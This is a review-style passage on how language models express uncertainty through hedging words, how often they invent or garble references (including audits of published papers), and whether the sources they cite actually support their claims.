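The error also depends on the probabilities that the researchers assigned. If they had given "possibly" a value of 0.50, the last gap would be zero and the error would fall to 0.105, even though the model's answers would be the same.

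A model could also get a perfect score by attaching "probably" to every answer and being right 70% of the time, but this would not help readers spot the wrong answers. Researchers therefore usually report a second measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the earlier example it is about 0.65.

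### Scores on questions with known answers

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built their table of probabilities from human ratings. Four models wrote answers at several levels of confidence, and people rated 10,000 of these from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded. The researchers trained a small program on part of the ratings so that it could score any sentence, including one with no hedge. They tested it on sentences with at least three ratings close to the average for their level. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings passed that filter, so the raters agreed more about the test sentences than ordinary readers would.

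They used the program to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. They asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The calibration error leaves out refusals, while the AUROC counts them as zero confidence.

| Model | Error, plain question | Error, asked to hedge | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
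| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, and GPT-5 hardly changed. Asking for a percentage instead of a hedge lowered GPT-5-mini's error to 0.29 but sharply raised Claude's, to 0.49.

These errors are large partly because the questions are difficult. On two easier sets, GPT-5-mini's error with the plain question was 0.25 and 0.29. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also found that calibration depended on difficulty, in a preregistered study of models' confidence, though not specifically of their hedges. Models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Calibration error therefore depends on both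 the model and the questions, so the SimpleQA figures can't be assumed to hold for medical advice.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of hedges to use when answering questions, including science exam and medical questions. From earlier psychological research, they compiled values for 115 hedges, each based on an average of 336 people's ratings, and tested whether these values separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The values did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. On the science questions, GPT-4o's hedges scored about five points higher on AUROC than two standard measures of uncertainty computed from its output.

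Duan and colleagues also reversed the procedure, fitting a value for each hedge to the model's record of right and wrong answers. A hedge used mostly with right answers received a high value. Models often used "possible" for answers that were much more likely to be right than the word suggests to people. A researcher can correct for this with the fitted values, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer can rely only on the word's ordinary meaning.

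### Matching words to internal confidence

Researchers also judge hedges by whether they match the model's internal confidence, regardless of whether its answer is right. They call this "faithful calibration", meaning faithful to the model's confidence, not to a source. They estimate that confidence in two main ways.

The first uses token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next token and rescales them to add up to one. If they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the confidence in A is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. For a short written answer, the researcher can ask the model whether the answer is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

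The second method needs only the model's text. The researcher asks the same question many times and checks how often the new answers contradict the first. For example, 4 of 20 new answers might contradict the first, 14 agree with it and 2 do neither. If each of those 2 counts as half a contradiction, the total is 5 and the confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Both methods can give a high figure for a false claim. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all 20 answers. The word "certainly" would then mislead the reader even though it matched the model's internal confidence.

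Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used the second method to test whether models use hedges consistently, a more lenient question than earlier researchers had asked. If a model used "perhaps" everywhere for claims it was 90% confident in, readers could learn to interpret it, even though people don't use the word that way. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3, on 11 datasets of general knowledge, science questions, reasoning and other tasks. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence, and drew 20 further answers to each question. For every hedge that a model used at least ten times in a dataset, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing that hedge. They treated the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own.

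They then used these averages to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. The table gives the predictions' average error, from 0 to 1, for new questions from the same dataset and for questions from other datasets. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by their mean. "Ranking" measures how well the order of the hedges agrees between datasets, where 1 means an identical order.

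| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Range of all 13 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.12–0.29 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.32–0.90 |

A hedge predicted GPT-5's confidence to within 11 points on familiar material but only to within 26 points on other material. One reason is that the same hedge, such as "probably", tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. The correlation between the average confidence behind a hedge and the model's accuracy on the dataset was 0.6 or higher in eight of the 13 models.

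The ranking figures are better, but much of the agreement comes from plain statements. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not drop like this for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. For most models, then, a reader can take a hedge as a warning but can't rely much on whether it was "likely" or "probably".

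Liu and Cohan's other conclusion from the low spread, that models hardly distinguish between hedges, is less convincing. They reproduce a survey that gives people's median probabilities for 16 phrases. A model normally offers the answer it considers most likely, so it would mostly need the eight phrases from "about even" (50%) to "almost certain" (95%), which have a spread of about 0.2 by the same formula. Several of the models come close to or exceed that figure, though the two newest Gemini models, at 0.08, fall well short. The errors across datasets and the unstable rankings are better evidence that models use hedges inconsistently.

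The study covers short answers, with the models' reasoning modes off or at their lowest setting. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges were better calibrated when it reasoned first, so these results may understate how well calibrated a model's hedges can be with more reasoning.

### How readers take a hedge

Readers disagree about what hedges mean, so they would interpret even a perfectly consistent model's hedges differently. In the survey that Liu and Cohan reproduce, respondents agreed fairly closely on "likely", which the middle half placed between 65% and 75%. The ranges were wider for "unlikely" (10% to 30%) and "we believe" (65% to 85%).

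*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models assign to 11 expressions with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher. The worst case was "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Few people chose a number near 37%, because some put the word near zero and others near 50%. The models gave these numbers when asked what the words mean, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that their use of the words may be less orderly.

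Some researchers now represent each hedge with a distribution instead of a single number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses three models to score how confident a sentence sounds, ignoring its content, and fits a distribution to the scores. The distribution represents disagreement among the scores better than an average does, but readers of a single answer still have to choose one interpretation.

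The wording of a reply affects whether readers rely on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions and only the opening of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied less on hedged openings, though Japanese hedges discouraged them less than English ones did.

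In a separate test on exam questions, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong, compared with 38% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Rathi and colleagues multiply each error rate by the reliance rate to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer that sounded sure. Their estimates for English are about 7% for GPT-4o and 25% for Llama. These estimates are rough at best, because the reliance rate was measured on geography trivia and the error rates on exam questions.

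People relied even more on plain openings, such as "The answer is…", than on emphatic ones. A rewrite that drops "may" from the migraine conclusion can therefore increase readers' trust as much as one that adds "definitely". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that earlier GPT, LLaMA and Claude models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, and that they overused expressions of certainty when asked how confident they were.

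Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Participants saw the complete answer with an explanation, but not the model's internal confidence. With the models' usual explanations, participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

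Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the ratings of versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, but people's reactions to "I am not sure" have probably changed less than the models have.

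The matched wording did not make people's answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they weren't allowed to look up the answers. A patient who reads "I am not sure" can ask a doctor, and the experiment did not measure that benefit.

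## How often do models invent references?

Models without a search tool invent references often, but the rate varies widely with the model, the field and the request. In one 2026 test, researchers found no matching work for 14% of one model's references and for 95% of another's. Published papers contain far fewer invented references, in most collections well under one in a hundred, but the number has risen steeply since 2024.

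A model can write "I think" before a fact it is unsure of, but a reference has no place for a hedge, so a guessed year looks the same as a remembered one.

### How a plausible reference comes about

Suppose a user asks a model for a trial of the migraine tablet in men. No such trial exists, and the model has no search tool. It writes the reference as it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token:

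1. It starts with the authors. Its training text contained many headache papers, so certain surnames from that field are likely here.
2. After those surnames and that request, some title words become likely, such as "Efficacy and safety in men with migraine: a randomised, placebo-controlled trial".
3. After such a title, the name of a headache journal is likely.
4. After all this, a recent year is likely, followed by a volume and page numbers in the usual format.

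Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the parts suit one another. The probability of the whole reference is

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(journal | authors, title) × P(year | authors, title, journal),

where every factor also depends on the request. A high value means that the reference resembles those in the training text. No factor represents whether anybody ever published the work.

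The same procedure produces correct references to famous papers. If a title followed the same authors' names hundreds of times in training, nearly all the probability falls on that title. When a paper appeared only once, the probability spreads over many similar titles. If the right title has a probability of 0.3, the right journal 0.7 and the right year 0.5, the model will get all three right only about one time in ten (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105).

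Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) say in *GhostCite* that models invent references by combining names, terms and venues that often occur in the same field. In their experiments, none of the references Grok 4 gave on artificial intelligence were real. Most recombined pieces of the example papers in the researchers' prompt.

Invented references change from one attempt to the next, as we would expect if they are guesses. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests three times. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Xu and colleagues also found that models repeated their real references much more consistently than their invented ones.

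### Invented works and garbled references

Some references that fail a check still point to real works. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) distinguish a rephrased title from a "fully mysterious" citation. With a rephrased title, the listed authors did publish a similar paper at the location given. With a fully mysterious citation, the location doesn't exist or holds an unrelated paper, and a web search finds nothing similar. A reader who meets the migraine trial under a slightly wrong title can still find it and check the claim, which is impossible for the trial in men because it never took place.

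Researchers often count both kinds as "hallucinated", and their choice of cutoff can change the rate by more than half. Naser collected 69,557 references from the ten models, looked for each in three databases, and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which was 41.7% of the total. But 58.3% of the references counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79, a band that Naser labels "probable real". GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for a sample of 75 from that band and classified 71 as real. If the whole band counts as real, the hallucination rate falls to 17.4%.

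The scoring can also be too lenient. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes. An invented paper could score 70 and be classed as "probable real" if it shared the authors, the year and half the title words with a real one. Naser's finding that only 6% of the hallucinated references resembled no indexed work doesn't show that outright invention is rare, because a model that invents a migraine trial, for example, will nearly always use words from the titles of real migraine trials.

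### Tests of models

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), whose study Naser summarizes. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, which suggested that the problem would shrink as models improved.

Naser's results only partly support that hope. The models had to name papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The strict column below counts references scoring under 80 as hallucinated, and the lenient column counts only those scoring under 65.

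| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

OpenAI's small model improved greatly between generations, while Anthropic's got somewhat worse. Within the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families, the larger model did better. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave fewer than half as many references as most of the others, so part of their advantage may come from stopping when they ran out of real papers to cite.

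Even the strict figures probably make the models look more reliable than they are. When the models had to recall papers unaided, Naser reports that 55.0% of their references failed the strict check for requests for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for requests for recent ones. Both rates are far above the overall 41.7%, so the overall figure must include other, more reliable references, presumably from a task in which the models picked papers from a list of real ones.

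Xu and colleagues tested 13 models in 40 areas of computer science. They asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and extracted 331,809 from the replies. They searched for each title and counted a reference as invalid if no real title was at least 90% similar. They checked 400 of the invalid references by hand, and 392 were false. Their method compares only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counts as valid. The last two columns show the areas with the lowest and highest average rates.

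| Model | All areas | Computation and language | Digital libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.2% | 8.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 3.0% | 38.2% |
| Claude 4 | 21.8% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 23.5% | 9.3% | 71.2% |
| Kimi | 41.9% | 35.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 4 | 45.8% | 23.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 38.8% | 93.0% |
| Gemini | 59.5% | 20.6% | 89.9% |
| ERNIE | 71.9% | 40.1% | 94.5% |
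| Seed | 78.6% | 49.5% | 99.7% |
| Grok 4 | 80.0% | 45.3% | 99.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 66.0% | 98.1% |
| Hunyuan | 94.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |

GPT-5 invented about half its references in Xu and colleagues' test, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in Naser's. The larger model is unlikely to know fewer papers, but the tests differed. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, whereas Naser asked for at least eight and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. Naser's total also seems to include references the models picked from supplied lists. Each rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and anyone who quotes one should say what the researchers asked for.

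### How the request and the field change the rate

Models have the most trouble recalling recent papers. All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for papers from 2020 to 2025 than for seminal ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. The 99% figure is unsurprising, since a model can't have memorised papers that appeared after its training ended. This problem particularly affects scientists, because they often ask models what is new in their field.

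The field matters for a similar reason. Naser's rates ran from 26.6% in artificial intelligence, where most papers are free to read online, to 50.1% in structural engineering, where many are behind paywalls. Familiarity also matters within a field. In a study by Linardon and colleagues that Naser cites, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% of those on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Sparse training text may not explain everything. Claude 4's rate jumped from 1.6% in one branch of computer science to 97.2% in another, and something about the prompts may have contributed to such a large difference, as it did for Grok 4.

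When models cite real works, they tend to choose famous ones, as the smaller versions of Galactica did. In Naser's test, the typical real reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. This bias was strongest in the two models with the lowest fabrication rates. A model can apparently avoid inventing papers by keeping to well-known ones, which is of little help to a researcher looking for an obscure trial.

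Strict citation requirements may also backfire. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a model that must cite a source for every sentence will run out of sources it knows before it finishes writing.

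Naser goes further and concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because the models gave no references in 3,030 answers when nobody asked for them. But the instructions for those answers told the models not to cite any papers, authors or references. The result therefore shows that the models followed instructions, not what they would do if a user asked about migraine without mentioning references.

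### Does a search tool solve the problem?

A model with a search tool can copy a title from a database record instead of composing one. This should prevent most outright inventions, but no large test seems to have measured how often current chatbots invent references when they use their own search tools.

Xu and colleagues switched on online search and step-by-step reasoning together for half of their requests and saw no consistent effect. However, they caution that they reached all the models through an intermediary service, whose search setting may not have activated the developers' own tools. Their result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that do search.

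Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a paper and failed every time, although its references still contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. They expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve. Their trial was informal, and its result conflicts with the 50.9% that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5, perhaps because ChatGPT can look things up. However, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that fabrication rates for legal citations are likely not improving in free and low-cost models.

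All the models in Naser's and Xu's tests now have successors, and Naser deliberately left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning. The figures are for models working from memory alone. A user whose chatbot has searched successfully should expect more garbled details and fewer invented works, but nobody yet knows how many fewer.

### What audits of published papers have found

Researchers can also count the invented references in published papers. In 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The papers had appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a full-text archive, between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the team found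 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 articles. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were false.

The proportion of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

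Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, arrive at a much larger number. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint repositories: arXiv for mathematics, physics and computing, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science and law. They did not try to decide which individual references were false. They measured how many had a title that they couldn't match to any known work, and compared this with the level before people began using chatbots. If 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.3 points to models. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

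| Repository | Invented references, share of all | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four repositories gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many good ones, so the total is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless manuscripts.

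Computer scientists have audited their own conferences, where use of models is common. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025 for *HalluCitation Matters*. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match, and the researchers checked these by hand, confirming a false reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers.

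Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had 308 affected papers over the six years. Bienz and colleagues cite a separate scan by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, that reported more than 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In their own audit of four conferences on high-performance computing, Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable or rephrased cited titles in the 2021 papers, but found 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of 353 papers.

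Invented references are much rarer in published work than in tests of models, because most published references don't come from a model's memory. If models invent a third of the references they recall, and 0.3% of published references are invented, then authors took only about 1% of their references from models without checking them. The other two-thirds of these unchecked references would be real works.

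Some authors don't check the references a model gives them. Of the 75 AI users in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 65 said they always verified such references, but 13 admitted citing papers a model had suggested without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey may over-represent careful researchers or people worried about the problem.

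### Why the estimates differ so much

The two large audits both covered PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of invented references in that archive for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

The most likely reason is that the teams examined different sets of references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references and dropped the 23% without a PubMed number, the identifier that PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no PubMed number, so a reference to one could stay in the sample only if it carried a made-up number or another article's number. The exclusion therefore probably removed many fabricated references. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated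 how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabricated ones it had missed. The team's count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate a likely lower bound, because they looked only for false titles and accepted a title as real if several papers in Google Scholar had cited it, though invented references can also be cited repeatedly. But their method can overcount too, because it assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their earlier level. If authors now cite more software, web pages or brand-new preprints than they did in 2022, some of the increase does not come from invented references. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the baseline would change the estimate for PubMed Central by more than a third. The researchers report that further checks gave consistent results, which makes a large error less likely.

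The conference audits differ in other ways:

| Audit | What counted as false | Papers affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No such title, or a badly wrong one | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such paper, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | No such title, or a rephrased one | 3.7% |

Sakai and colleagues examined mainly references that mentioned arXiv or a language-technology conference, so they must have missed false references to other journals. Xu and colleagues found only about one invalid reference in 3,000 over the six years. They checked 400 references that their software had passed, found no false ones, and took this as a sign of high recall. But a sample of 400 is too small to rule out errors this rare. Even at the 0.39% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, it would have contained no false references about one time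 in five.

Rates per paper and rates per reference are also confused. The rate per paper is much higher, because papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central have about 50 references each. If 0.27% of references were false and each false reference were in a different paper, about 14% of papers would contain one.

The true figure for biomedicine therefore lies somewhere in a wide range, probably nearer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, since the reasons to think that Topaz and colleagues undercounted are stronger. The rise is much more certain than the level, because five teams using different methods on different papers all found a sharp increase.

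### Can the audits show that AI is the cause?

Papers contained untraceable references before ChatGPT existed. For example, a paper at a 2022 security conference cited an article from the proceedings of a 2021 meeting, but Xu and colleagues searched those proceedings and did not find it. Untraceable references appeared in an average of 0.89% of papers in the earlier period and 1.61% in 2025. If errors like these continued at the earlier rate, they would account for more than half of the 2025 figure.

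False references can also spread without help from a model. Sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite a well-known article on image recognition under the same wrong title, probably because the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, returned that title. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent conference paper that was listed on Google Scholar and cited by other authors. An author could have copied that entry without using a chatbot, and a chatbot that searched Google Scholar could have copied it too. In Bienz and colleagues' audit, one otherwise untraceable title appeared on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a manuscript. Somebody had posted an unfinished text with empty figures under that title on the day the citing paper was due.

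According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues also could not determine what caused the fabricated references they found. They list paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. These can overlap, since a paper mill may use a model.

There is nevertheless good evidence that AI is the main cause of the *increase*. Zhao and colleagues estimated model use in each arXiv subfield from the wording of abstracts. Subfields with more signs of use had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers. Copying errors and faulty databases don't obviously explain that pattern, or why the numbers jumped in so many fields after 2023. But an average over thousands of papers can't show what a particular author did, so Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference alone should not lead to a penalty. In the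 papers that Bienz and colleagues examined, no authors acknowledged using AI to generate references. One paper contained a link with a tag that ChatGPT adds, though its authors had declared using AI only for help with grammar.

### Who writes them, and who gets the credit

Invented references are more common in papers by small teams and by authors with little experience. Zhao and colleagues counted each last author's publications up to 2022. Last authors on papers with invented references had about 62% fewer publications on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central than last authors on similar papers from the same field and time. A newcomer has read less and is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title, and a solo author has nobody else to notice it.

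By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues think models may be helping inexperienced or careless researchers produce many unreliable papers. That may be so, but people who had published little by 2022 include many doctoral students, whose output would have grown by 2025 anyway.

Names in invented references are less likely than those in real ones to belong to a known author. When they do, that author has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the authors in comparable real references, and is somewhat more likely to have a male name. This fits how a model composes a reference, since the most likely surname in a field is usually a famous one.

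False credit can harm the researchers who receive it and mislead readers who trust them. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* page describes an editorial on higher education in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. If a model credits two headache researchers with a trial in men, doctors who respect them may believe the result, and the researchers may have to explain that they never ran it.

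Review articles can spread the harm further, because doctors read them in place of the original studies. The University of Eastern Finland reports that some fabricated references have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care. Checks before publication catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there. Corrections after publication are even rarer. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

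## Do the real sources that models cite support what they say?

The sources often support only part of what the models write. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that the links in leading models' web reports nearly always worked and mostly led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them, depending on the model. Medical researchers also misquote their sources, about one time in six. Whether models do worse than people depends largely on how strictly the evaluators judge support.

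### What an accurate citation requires

A citation supports a sentence when the source exists and says what the sentence asserts, at the same strength. Suppose a model writes that the migraine tablet reduces migraine days in adults, and cites the trial of 120 women. The trial is real and on the right topic, but it included no men, and the paper says only that the tablet "may" reduce migraine days. The citation therefore fails, though less badly than a reference to a paper on back pain would.

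The model also has to credit the right source. If it cites a review article that mentions the trial, instead of the trial itself, it is making a "secondary quotation". Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, note that many researchers count these as errors. Readers don't find the claim in its original form, the review gets the credit instead of the people who produced the data, and secondary quotations are often wrong.

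Finally, a writer should not leave out contrary evidence. If a second trial of the tablet found no effect, a model that cites only the first misleads its readers, even if the citation is accurate. Evaluators can't detect this by checking only the citations in the text, because they need to know what else the model could have cited. Few evaluations check for selective citation, and Baethge and Jergas did not cover it either.

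A source can pass all these tests and still be a poor basis for action. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A leaflet from 2009 may support a sentence about a drug's dose but be too old for a patient to rely on.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an early benchmark (a standard set of tasks and scores) for citation support. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, gave models 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the wider web, and asked for answers that cited the passages. A separate model judged whether each sentence followed from the passages it cited.

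Write φ(passages, sentence) = 1 if the sentence follows from the passages, and 0 if it doesn't. The two main scores are:

- **Citation recall**, the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence counts if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for all its cited passages taken together.
- **Citation precision**, the share of citations that contribute support. A citation scores zero if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores zero if it cannot support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without help.

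Here is an invented answer about the migraine tablet, with four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a 12-week trial, women aged 40 to 60 on the tablet had 1.2 fewer migraine days a month than those on a placebo." | Trial report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "The tablet is cheaper than the older drug and causes less nausea." | Price list; comparison of side effects | Yes, from both together | 2 of 2 |
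| "Migraine is more common in women than in men." | Population survey; trial report | Yes, from the survey | 1 of 2 |
| "The tablet also works in men." | None | No | – |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. The price list counts because the comparison of side effects can't support the sentence about cost and nausea without it. The trial report doesn't count for the sentence about how common migraine is, because it contains nothing on the subject and the survey is sufficient. Researchers often combine the two scores into one, called F1:

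F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / 1.55 = 0.77.

If the model had not cited the comparison of side effects, the sentence about cost and nausea would no longer be fully supported, and the price list would score zero even though it supports half of the sentence. Recall and precision would both fall to 50%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support.

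In their tests, ChatGPT had a recall of 74% and a precision of 73% on one set of factual questions. On open-ended "how" and "why" questions, about half the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. They also had ChatGPT answer the factual questions from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers were nearly as correct as the others, but recall was only 27%. The models are old, but the result is a reason to be wary of writing a paragraph first and then asking a chatbot to find references for it.

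### What a perfect score can hide

Recall and precision record only whether a source supports a sentence, so they depend on how strictly the judge defines support. If a model cites the trial report for "The tablet reduces migraine days in adults", a strict judge rejects the sentence as an overclaim, but a judge who asks only whether the passage reports this finding accepts it. The second judge would give an answer made up of such sentences 100% on both measures, even though every sentence overclaims.

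Even a strict judge can miss an overclaim when given only a short passage of the source. For example, the last 100 words of a paper might include "The tablet reduced migraine days and patients tolerated it well", while the fact that all the patients were women appears several pages earlier. A model that copies this sentence is faithful to the passage, but its readers won't know that the tablet was tested only on women.

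A model could also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying and citing the first passage it retrieved. Gao and colleagues therefore scored correctness and fluency as well, which exposed the copying.

### Medical answers

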